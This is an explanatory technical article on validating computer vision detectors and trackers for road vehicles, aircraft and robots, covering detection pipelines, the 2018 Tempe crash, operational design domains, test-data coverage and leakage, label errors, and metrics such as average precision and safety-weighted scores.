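# Validating computer vision models for aircraft, road vehicles and robots

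## What detectors and trackers do, and what validating them means

An object detector is a program, today usually a neural network, that finds objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "aircraft", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker links these detections across video frames, so that thirty boxes around the same cyclist become one record with a position, speed and direction. Aircraft, road vehicles and robots use detectors and trackers to avoid collisions, to navigate and to keep moving machinery clear of people.

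Validating such a system means gathering evidence, before it enters service, that it is good enough for its intended use. A detector can score well on many photographs and still miss an object that matters on a given road. Whether a miss causes harm also depends on the software that uses the detector's output, so it helps to first follow a single camera frame through the whole chain.

### From camera frame to braking decision

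The detector takes in the frame as a grid of pixels and returns a list of candidate boxes, usually many more than there are objects in view. A first filter drops every candidate whose confidence score is below a threshold, which engineers choose to suit the machine. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five detectors on the same images of a stop sign, set any single score under 0.20 to zero, and required the mean of the five to reach 0.75. They chose these values for their own scenario, not as a general safety benchmark. A warehouse robot might work with a lower threshold, while a fast car would need a much higher one.

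Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object. Software finds these duplicates by computing the intersection over union (IoU) of pairs of boxes, which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, suppose two boxes each measure 100 by 100 pixels, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side of the other. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 8,000/12,000 = 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

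Detectors usually remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes whose IoU with it is above a set cut-off, and repeats with the next-highest box left. The cut-off matters most in crowds. If two pedestrians walk side by side and their boxes have an IoU of 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 deletes one of them. A cut-off of 0.8 keeps both but lets more true duplicates through. Engineers have to tune the cut-off by hand, which makes deployed systems fragile according to *YOLO26* (2025), a description of a recent model in the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), by the model's developers Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, reports that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS. YOLO26 and several other models avoid it by learning to produce one box per object.

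Next comes the tracker. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, set out the steps of a minimal version:

1. For every object already on record, predict where its box should be in the new frame.
2. Compute the IoU between each predicted box and each new detection, and find the best overall pairing.
3. Attach each matched detection to its track, serving established tracks first and tentative ones afterwards.
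4. Open a tentative track for any confident detection left over, and confirm it once it has lasted a minimum number of frames.
5. Keep predicting the position of a track that has lost its object, and drop the track if no match turns up within a set number of frames.

The prediction in the first step usually comes from a Kalman filter, a method that combines a forecast with a noisy measurement. The textbook version assumes linear motion and noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) explains that trackers often relax these assumptions and still get satisfactory results where objects move mostly in straight lines. On videos of dancers, who do not move that way, Yang and colleagues measured a detection accuracy of 80 out of 100, against 67 for the same tracker design on videos of streets and malls. But accuracy in linking boxes to the right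 person was 43 on the dance videos and 71 on the others. A good detection result is therefore little evidence of how well the tracker works.

The frame counts in steps 4 and 5 also affect safety. Yang and colleagues got slightly better scores when they confirmed a track after two frames instead of three, and they kept lost tracks for about one second of video. But their videos show pedestrians and dancers, and a vehicle maker might accept the short delay of waiting for a third frame to get fewer phantom objects. A tracker can also drop a track too early. *Dynamic Object Detection and Tracking in Construction* (2026) describes a tracker for moving objects on building sites that gives each track a "life" counter, which refills with every matched detection and otherwise runs down. When a moving object stopped for a while, its counter could quickly reach zero, and the tracker dropped the object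 although it was still there. To prevent this, the developers topped up the counter whenever the camera-based detector still confirmed the object.

Planning software then uses the tracks to decide whether to warn, steer or brake, and it must decide in time for the action to work. In the stop-sign study, the stopping distance in metres is the reaction distance, *s* × *r* / 3.6, plus the braking distance, *s*² / (250 × *f*), where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 48 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). Vassilev and colleagues therefore required the mean confidence to rise above 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and to stay there, because the planning software might stop braking too early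 if the confidence dropped again.

### Errors, and the data that reveal them

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. A predicted box normally counts as a match if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled box. An unmatched labelled object is a miss, or false negative, and an unmatched predicted box is a false alarm, or false positive. Raising the confidence threshold generally gives fewer false alarms and more misses. For road vehicles, Vassilev and colleagues link false alarms to unnecessary "phantom" braking and misses to a failure to react to real hazards. Misplaced boxes can lead a vehicle to misjudge distances, and tracking errors can lead it to misjudge where other road users are going.

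The 0.5 rule is harder to meet for distant objects. A faraway pedestrian may fill a box of only 10 by 10 pixels. If the predicted box is 4 pixels too far to one side, the two boxes share 60 pixels and cover 140, so the IoU is 0.43. The evaluator records a miss and a false alarm, even if the box was accurate enough to start slowing the car. The large box in the earlier example passed despite being off by 20 pixels. Training can add to the problem. Jocher and colleagues point out that a common training method gives the smallest objects no learning signal, because no reference point falls inside their boxes after the network has shrunk the image. This weakness follows from the geometry, but they present their own model as the fix, so its effectiveness needs outside confirmation.

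Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training or where to put the confidence threshold. They leave the test set unused until the end, because repeated tuning against any set of images makes the score on those images misleadingly high.

It is easy to split video incorrectly into training and validation data. MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos, has no official validation set, and most earlier studies trained on the first half of each video and validated on the second. Yang and colleagues object that many of the same people appear in both halves, in front of the same background, so they assigned each whole video to either training or validation. The same reasoning suggests splitting vehicle or aircraft data by drive or flight,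 and perhaps by location.

Even with a clean split, a test only measures how a model performs on the kind of data its developers collected. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The five detectors in the stop-sign study were trained on a general-purpose image collection, and the researchers ran them on scenes from a driving simulator and recordings from a test car. In service, the shift may come from a new city, a different camera or an object that nobody thought to label. A randomly drawn test set often contains few or no such cases.

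### Verification, validation and the Tempe crash

Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation is checking whether that specification is right for the intended use. Suppose a specification requires a detector to recognise stop signs from 26 metres at 30 mph. Tests may verify that it does, but the specification would still be wrong for a car that also drives in the rain, where stopping takes about 51 metres. The "validation set" in machine learning is used to tune a model, and a good score on it doesn't show that the system meets its specification or that the specification is right.

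A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how the two come apart. At night, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle combined lidar (distance measurement by laser), radar and cameras, so this was not a purely camera-based system, but it had the same chain of detection, tracking and decision. Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened:

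| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
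| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Audible alert; gradual slowdown planned |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and the formula above gives a stopping distance of about 48 metres on dry asphalt at its speed of 45 mph. However, the tracker discarded an object's history whenever the object was reclassified, so the software kept losing the evidence that something was moving across the road.

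After the software detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The company relied mainly on the human operator in such an emergency, but the operator was looking down until about one second before impact.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Much of its behavior followed its design, but the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Checking the software against that design would not have exposed the gap. Road testing had not exposed it either, although Uber's test fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had limited the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, by route, speed and weather, but not by light.

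### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Makers of conventional aviation software must connect each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software satisfies it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes. In such software, a programmer can point to the lines that implement a given rule. A trained detector's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights that training adjusted together, so no line or weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian at 40 metres in the dark".

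Standard measures of test quality lose their meaning for the same reason. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests has run, and low coverage is a sign of untested behaviour. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) notes that neural networks lack the explicit control flow that code coverage relies on. A typical detector runs nearly the same code on a photograph of an empty road as on one of a crowd, so full coverage would show very little about how thoroughly it had been tested.

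SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would have to contain. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has since worked on "learning assurance" in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*. The term refers to planned and documented activities that justify confidence in a trained model.

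A detector can give the wrong answer even when all its hardware works. Engineers have long handled random hardware failures, such as a failed memory chip or a loose camera cable, with self-tests, spare units and estimated failure rates. A spare computer does not help when the model itself is wrong, because a second copy of the same model, given the same image, will normally make the same mistake.

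Road-vehicle standards reflect this difference. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures and systematic faults. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or insufficient performance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) places the performance limits of AI components under ISO 21448, since ISO 26262 was not designed for them. In Tempe, the failure to allow for jaywalkers was an insufficient specification, and the unstable classification can be read as insufficient performance.

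### The meaning of "deep validation"

Here, "deep validation" means assessment that goes beyond one average score. No known standard defines the phrase. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Validation*, used it much more narrowly, for a research method that flags unusual inputs to neural networks.

An average score can hide complete failure in one condition. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them at night, a detector that finds everyone by day and nobody at night still finds 95% of them. Deep validation therefore breaks results down by condition and tests the model with fog, darkness, partly hidden objects and inputs chosen to cause errors. It repeats the measurements on the computer that the vehicle or robot will carry, where a compressed model may produce different results or produce them too late. It also tests the detector and tracker inside the complete system, where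 a one-second delay or a discarded track can matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy.

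## Setting requirements and building the test data

Before engineers can decide whether a detector passes a test, they have to specify how well it must perform and in which conditions. They derive the required performance from the harm a wrong output could cause and take the conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). These requirements determine which images the test set must contain.

### From a hazard to a detector requirement

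A car on a town street must be able to stop before it hits a pedestrian crossing ahead. Suppose it drives at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), needs 0.5 seconds between the first usable image and the start of braking, and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 14 × 0.5 = 7 metres during the delay and 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 metres while braking, so the system has to detect the pedestrian from at least 23.3 metres away.

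A detector works on pixels, so we need to convert this stopping distance into a size in the image. An object's height in pixels is roughly the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With an illustrative focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult at 23.3 metres is about 146 pixels tall, and a 1.1-metre child is about 94. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 39.7 metres and the child's height in the image falls to 55 pixels. A test set full of 146-pixel adults would miss the most important case, the child on the wet road.

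The half-second has to cover the combined delay of the camera, detector, tracker and brakes. At 20 frames per second, a tracker that waits for a third detection adds 0.1 seconds after the first, and the car travels 1.4 metres in that time.

The same formula shows how different the task is in the air. A light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, 3.2 km away, is about 14 pixels wide in a camera with a focal length of 4,000 pixels (again an illustrative value). Its fuselage may be only two or three pixels high. At a closing speed of 120 m/s, 27 seconds remain, so the detector has much more time than in the car but far fewer pixels to work with. The IoU rule, already hard to meet for distant pedestrians, is even less suitable here. If the labelled box is 14 by 3 pixels and the predicted one is 2 pixels too high, their IoU is 0.2, although the direction is wrong by only about 0.03 degrees. For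 this task, it makes more sense to state the permitted error as an angle.

A requirement for a car might read: "For every pedestrian at least 1.1 metres tall in the car's path, the system shall confirm a track before the distance falls below 40 metres, in at least a stated share of encounters." The share is measured over encounters rather than frames because the tracker can bridge a miss in one frame, but a run of misses can cause a crash. The required share depends on the accident rate the operator can accept and on how many failures a driver or a second sensor would catch. This share also determines how many trials the test needs.

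False alarms need a separate requirement, since a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. At 20 frames per second, the detector processes 72,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm in 0.1% of frames means 72 false alarms an hour. The tracker will discard many isolated false alarms, but not those caused by a poster of a person that triggers the detector in every frame.

Engineers often begin with a round number as the accuracy target. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's report on a research project for EASA, describes an aircraft damage detector with a target of 95% accuracy. The executive summary of the consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* lists what such a figure means and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed among the common problems in industrial development. The distribution matters because errors spread over shallow dents pose a different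 risk from errors that include most of the lightning strikes.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Nobody can list every conceivable driving situation (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026), so engineers describe the ODD with parameters. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a taxonomy, which contains the parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which contains the relations between parameters. In one of their examples, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

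For the car above, the ranges might be 0 to 14 m/s for speed, up to 10 mm an hour for rain, and any level of light. A dependency could limit the speed to 10 m/s on wet, unlit streets, which would cut the stopping distance there from 39.7 to 21.7 metres. Without this dependency, the ODD would permit the top speed in the worst conditions because each value is within its own range.

The choice of parameter matters too. Christensen and colleagues describe night driving in rain as driving between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. But at 6 p.m. in June it is still light in much of Europe, so the height of the sun or a measured light level would be a better parameter for a camera. A description of roads and weather also easily leaves out conditions that exist only at the camera, such as dirt on the lens or motion blur.

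Machine-readable formats allow software to compare the ODD with the recorded conditions of each test image. ASAM's OpenODD is one such format, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses a configuration language for the same purpose. These formats can help detect a value outside its range, but not a parameter that nobody included. They would not have revealed the gap in Tempe, where the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

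### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can usually state the ranges, but the dependencies are harder, especially when they involve weather. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore reconstruct the ODD from recorded operation. Their input is a list of recorded conditions, each a point with one number per parameter, that count as inside the ODD. Users can add points that they know to be outside. The procedure is as follows:

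1. Set some of the inside points aside for calibration, and merge near-identical records among the rest.
2. Place a bell-shaped function on each remaining point. Its value, the affinity, is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with close neighbours get wider bells than isolated ones.
3. Combine the affinities at any new condition as 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…, so that two affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.8.
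4. Narrow the most influential bells until every known outside point has an affinity below a set limit.
5. Choose the threshold for membership so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of inside conditions, using the points set aside in step 1.

The researchers tested the method on artificial shapes and on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then classified a million new points for each. Over 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, it also excluded many points that were inside. The threshold was set to wrongly exclude 10% of points in conditions like those recorded, but the method accepted only 59% of all inside points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings didn't cover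 large parts of the ODDs.

The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's data, the hull still included 55% of test points from that region. The new method included 4%, and 0.6% when it was given the region's points as examples of what lies outside. The method was sensitive to its settings in a sparse five-dimensional test, where the default bell width and a fixed threshold gave an IoU of at most 0.03 between the reconstructed and true regions.

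A more basic limit is that the method finds where the data are dense, which may include unsafe conditions. If a fleet has often driven too fast in fog without a crash, the derived ODD will include fast driving in fog. The researchers did not test the method with mislabelled points or with a shift in the data between development and operation, and they present its output as one piece of evidence within a safety case. The method seems most useful for checking an ODD that experts have written.

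### Completeness, representativeness and coverage

Once the ODD exists, engineers can compare the test data with it. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) call data complete if they span the combinations in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. The paper requires both for sufficient coverage. Many other studies use "coverage" to mean only the share of the ODD that contains any data.

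To measure representativeness, Stefani and colleagues divide a parameter's range into bins and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum over all bins of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the share a bin should have and *Q* is the share it has in the data. For example, if a car will do 60% of its driving by day and 40% at night, but 90% of the test images show daylight, the divergence using natural logarithms is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. They suggest reading values under 0.15 as good or excellent, 0.30 to 0.50 as poor, and anything higher as a failure. They set these limits themselves because EASA prescribes none.

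The researchers applied the measure to simulated encounters between aircraft. The recorded altitude differences filled about 90% of the bins between −2,800 and +2,800 feet, but most records lay within 500 feet of zero. The KL divergence from the intended distribution was 1.04, a clear failure, although a second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". The researchers had assumed a bell curve for the intended distribution, based on expert knowledge, so the curve might be wrong instead of the data. Still, the example shows that data can reach nearly every part of a range in the wrong proportions.

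Making a test set representative also conflicts with covering rare cases. If one pedestrian in a hundred appears on an unlit street, a representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains only 100 such cases, perhaps three of them in fog. Developers have to add rare cases on purpose to have enough for testing, which makes the set less representative. One solution is to report results separately for each condition and then weight them by how often that condition occurs in service.

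### Counting combinations

Even a coarse description of the conditions produces many combinations. Suppose engineers distinguish between:

- five kinds of weather (clear, overcast, rain, fog, snow)
- four light levels (day, dusk, lit night, unlit night)
- three distance ranges (under 15 metres, 15 to 40 metres, over 40 metres)
- four object classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck)

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells, and each needs enough independent examples to estimate its miss rate. A fifth factor with five values, such as how much of the object is hidden, would raise the number to 1,200. Dependencies between factors remove some cells. For instance, if the ODD excludes objects beyond 40 metres in fog, 16 of the 240 cells are unnecessary.

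Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the work by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of weather and light, and each test case contains only one of them, so engineers need at least 20 cases. For these four factors, 20 well-chosen cases are enough. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists tools that generate such sets, including ACTS and PICT. Stefani and colleagues report that EASA's aviation guidance anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD parameters.

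A pairwise test set of 20 cases leaves 220 of the 240 cells empty. It guarantees a pedestrian on an unlit street, a pedestrian beyond 40 metres, and some object beyond 40 metres on an unlit street. It does not guarantee a pedestrian beyond 40 metres on an unlit street. The four factors form 248 triples of values, and each test case contains four, so 20 cases cover at most 80 triples, less than a third. Detectors may well fail on combinations like this, because darkness, distance and a small object all remove information from the same few pixels. A sensible plan starts with the pairs and adds every larger combination that the hazard analysis marks as dangerous.

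The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), on testing models that answer questions about images, points out that treating the type and strength of an input alteration as separate factors allows a smaller set of tests, but that set covers only lower-order interactions. If "fog" is a single value in a road detector's tests, every foggy test could contain only light haze. A cell may also look full when it holds a thousand frames of the same pedestrian.

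### Keeping the test set independent

Leakage means that information from the test set reaches the model during development. With video, shuffling the frames before splitting them causes leakage. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of frames to training and 20% to testing, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that the frame just before or just after a given test frame is in the training set. At 20 frames per second, the car moves at most 0.7 metres between those two frames, so the model has been trained on almost the same image and its test score is weak evidence of how it will perform on a new street.

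Splitting the data by whole drives or flights prevents this leakage. A claim that the detector works at airports absent from its training data requires a split by airport. Altered copies of images can also leak, so DataEval's *Data Integrity*, part of the documentation of a data-analysis tool, describes cleaning and splitting the data before applying random alterations during training. Synthetic images that developers build from test photographs can leak test data into training too.

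Independence is one of the data requirements in EASA's guidance, but researchers do not always check it. Stefani and colleagues, for example, state that they assumed it. As a safeguard, a separate team can collect and keep the final test set, and record each time the developers see a result from it. The number of frames also exaggerates how much evidence the set holds, since 100,000 frames from 40 drives contain far fewer than 100,000 independent cases.

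### When the labels are wrong

Ground truth usually comes from people who draw boxes around objects, and they make mistakes. If they overlook 30 of 1,030 pedestrians, a perfect detector is scored as having 30 false alarms. If 20 of the 1,000 objects they label as pedestrians are actually posters or statues, a perfect detector is scored as having 20 misses and a detection rate of 98%. A test set with this rate of false labels cannot verify a requirement of 99%, however many images it contains.

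Careful labellers can also disagree. When a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, one labeller may draw a box around the visible half and another around the whole body. The IoU of these boxes is 0.5. If only 40% of the body is visible, the IoU is 0.4, and a detector that matches the first labeller exactly would fail against the second. Written instructions need to specify which box to draw, and two people should label part of the data independently to show how much disagreement remains. Where objects are too small for people to see reliably, such as the 14-pixel aircraft, the positions of both aircraft recorded by satellite navigation can provide the ground truth.

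Software can flag suspicious labels for review, often by finding those that contradict a trained model's predictions. If reviewers check only the flagged labels, they miss every labelling error that the model also makes, and the corrected test set favours that model. They should therefore review a random sample too. A person also has to judge unusual images, because an extremely overexposed frame may come from a broken sensor or from low sun, which the detector has to handle.

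### What synthetic images can fill

Some cells, such as a child running into the road in fog at night, are too dangerous to fill with real recordings. Computer graphics can supply these images with exact labels and let engineers change one factor at a time. Synthetic images cannot show how often a situation occurs in service, and they contain only objects that someone has modelled. A pass on them is also weak evidence until tests show that the detector reacts to them as it does to real images. One such test is to compare miss rates on real and synthetic images in cells that contain both. It is also wise to report real and synthetic results separately.

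Adding many altered copies of real photographs can enlarge a dataset without making it much more varied. The MLEAP Consortium examined photographs of aircraft damage to which developers had added 20 altered copies for each original lightning strike and five for each dent. It measured each image's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. The median barely changed, although the range widened. The consortium concluded that the copies spread the existing information around without making the images more complex. A separate calculation by type of damage showed a clear rise for lightning strikes and little or no gain for one type of dent.

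### What EASA's MLEAP project found

MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA. Airbus Protect led it with the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. One of its tasks was to find methods for assessing whether data are complete and representative. The consortium reviewed more than 80 references and tried the most promising methods on simple data, then on aviation data, including the damage photographs and tables for drone collision avoidance.

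| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, which projects many variables onto a few axes | Collision-avoidance tables | Unexpected gaps, probably because most variables took only a few distinct values; inconclusive |
| Search for combinations with too few examples | Passenger list of the *Titanic*, as a trial | Found thinly filled combinations, but the user must choose the cut-off |
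| Entropy | Damage photographs | Useful as a coarse check |
| Neuron coverage, which records the parts of a network that respond to the data | Damage detector from the YOLO family | Hint that the different data sets resembled each other |
| Measures of how a network separates classes | Damage detector | Inconclusive; the method was designed for classification |

Some of the positive results are weak. The consortium inferred that the photographs were simple because their entropies were about 7, compared with a theoretical maximum of 19.6 or more. But if the calculation used the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, the maximum would be 8, and 7 would be high. *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which increasing neuron coverage was not reliably associated with finding more defects.

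The consortium concluded that no method measured completeness or representativeness directly, that none was sufficient alone, and that all needed expert interpretation. Estimating either property objectively requires knowing the true extent and distribution of conditions in service, which developers rarely know. The consortium recommended using the ODD to plan data collection, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what the data still lacks.

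The two DLR studies of 2026 have since made parts of this work more precise by defining a reproducible boundary for the ODD and comparing distributions numerically, but both used a few numerical flight variables. A camera image has millions of pixel values, so engineers must describe each image by parameters such as light, distance and weather before they can apply these methods. The methods cannot detect a gap in a condition that nobody recorded.

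## Measuring detection and tracking

Evaluators compare thousands of predicted boxes with a test set's ground truth and summarise the results in a few numbers. The most common one for detectors is average precision, which is useful for ranking models during development but doesn't show whether a detector meets a requirement such as confirming a pedestrian at least 40 metres ahead.

### Average precision

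Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Both change with the confidence threshold. To compute average precision (AP), evaluators sort all detections of one class by confidence and work down the list, as if they were lowering the threshold one box at a time. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes:

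| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the sum of the precision values, each multiplied by the rise in recall at that step. Recall rises by 0.25 at each of the three correct boxes, so AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, so that pedestrian adds nothing to the sum.

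Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values of all classes. A detector with an AP of 0.91 for trucks and 0.69 for its only other class has an mAP of 0.80, the same as a detector that scores 0.80 on both classes.

AP values from different benchmarks are often not comparable. nuScenes, a widely used collection of street scenes with labelled 3D boxes, counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. It also ignores results with a precision or recall below 0.1 (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023, *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*). *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) required an IoU of at least 0.7 and sampled the curve of precision against recall at 40 points.

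### What the average hides

AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. At a threshold of 0.5, a vehicle using the scores in the table would receive four boxes, three of them correct. If an engineer halved every score, the vehicle would receive none, but AP would still be 0.69. A deployed detector runs at one threshold, whereas AP also includes thresholds that nobody would use in service.

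AP also weights every object in a class equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* with a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and a vehicle 10 metres directly ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount. Averaging over classes creates a similar problem, because a distant parked car can affect mAP as much as a pedestrian in the vehicle's path.

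### Measures closer to the requirement

Engineers can instead fix the permitted rate of false alarms and report the miss rate at that setting. Suppose the five boxes in the table came from ten images. If engineers permit one false alarm per ten images, they can set the threshold at 0.5, and the detector misses 25% of the pedestrians. If they permit none, they need a threshold above 0.70, and the detector misses 50%. The permitted rate should come from the requirement, since even one false alarm per ten images means 7,200 an hour at 20 frames per second.

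For braking, the distance or time of the first stable detection is more informative than the share of frames with a miss. Suppose a car at 14 m/s approaches a pedestrian from 60 metres to 20 metres, which takes about 57 frames, and two detectors each miss the pedestrian in 17 of them. Detector A misses the first 17 frames, then detects the pedestrian in every frame from 48 metres on. Detector B misses the pedestrian only between 46 and 34 metres. Both miss 30% of the frames, but only detector A has a stable detection by the time the car is 40 metres away. Engineers have to define "stable" before the test, for example as no later gap of more than two frames.

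Measuring position errors in metres avoids IoU's bias against small objects. The direction of the error matters too. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) points out that a car tends to stop safely if the predicted box is closer than the real object, but may crash if the box is farther away.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to five errors on correctly matched objects: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The formula is NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors) / 10, with each error capped at 1. Because of this cap, an average velocity error of 1 m/s lowers the score as much as one of 10 m/s. NDS also penalises a box that is too close as much as one that is too far away by the same distance.

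Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, designed a score that accounts for the direction of the distance error. They multiply the share of the object that the box covers in the camera view by a distance ratio, which is below 1 only if the box is too far away. If a box covers 90% of a truck and the box's near side is at 22 metres instead of 20, the score is about 0.9 × 20/22 = 0.82. A box at 18 metres that covers the whole truck scores 1. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by drawing huge boxes too close to the car, which would cause constant phantom braking. The score also covers only boxes that match a real object, so the researchers average it with NDS to account for misses and false alarms.

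Evaluators can compute any of these measures separately for each slice of the test data, which is a subset that shares a condition such as distance. Suppose a test set has 200 pedestrians within 40 metres and 800 beyond. Detector A finds 180 of the near pedestrians and 640 of the far ones, and detector B finds 198 and 600. Detector A has the higher overall recall, 82% against 80%, but it misses 20 pedestrians within 40 metres while detector B misses two.

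False alarms are harder to assign to slices because they don't correspond to a real object. Evaluators can assign one to night or rain, which apply to the whole image, but not to "children" or "half-hidden pedestrians", which describe the object itself.

### Weighting objects by danger

Safety-weighted measures give a single score in which dangerous errors count more. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object three values between 0 and 1. The first depends on its current distance, the second on how close it will pass if both vehicles keep their velocities, and the third on how soon it will reach that closest point. Each value is 1 − (*x*/*limit*)², or 0 if the distance or time *x* is beyond the limit. They combine the values into a weight of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), so one high value is enough for a high weight.

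One setting uses limits of 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for the closest pass and 8 seconds for time. A departing car 24 metres away gets a weight of 1 − (24/30)² = 0.36, because the other two values are zero for departing objects. A car 15 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 3 seconds gets a weight of almost 1.

However, the distant parked car also gets a weight of almost 1 in this setting. If the vehicle drives at 14 m/s and will pass the parked car in 3.6 seconds, with 3 metres between their centres, the three values are 0, 0.98 and 0.80, which combine to 0.996. The method doesn't use lanes, so it treats an ordinary pass as a near-collision. The weight also depends heavily on the chosen limits. With limits of 5 metres for the pass and 2 seconds for time, it falls to 0.64.

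The researchers then computed precision and recall with these weights instead of counts, and from them a "critical average precision". They compared nine detectors on cars in 150 nuScenes sequences, using 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking for 567 combinations with a match limit of 0.5 metres, and for 1,425 with a match limit of 4 metres. In some settings, the detector with the highest AP did not have the highest critical average precision, so the choice of measure can change which detector a developer selects. The researchers did not connect the detectors to a vehicle, so they did not test whether the new choice causes fewer crashes.

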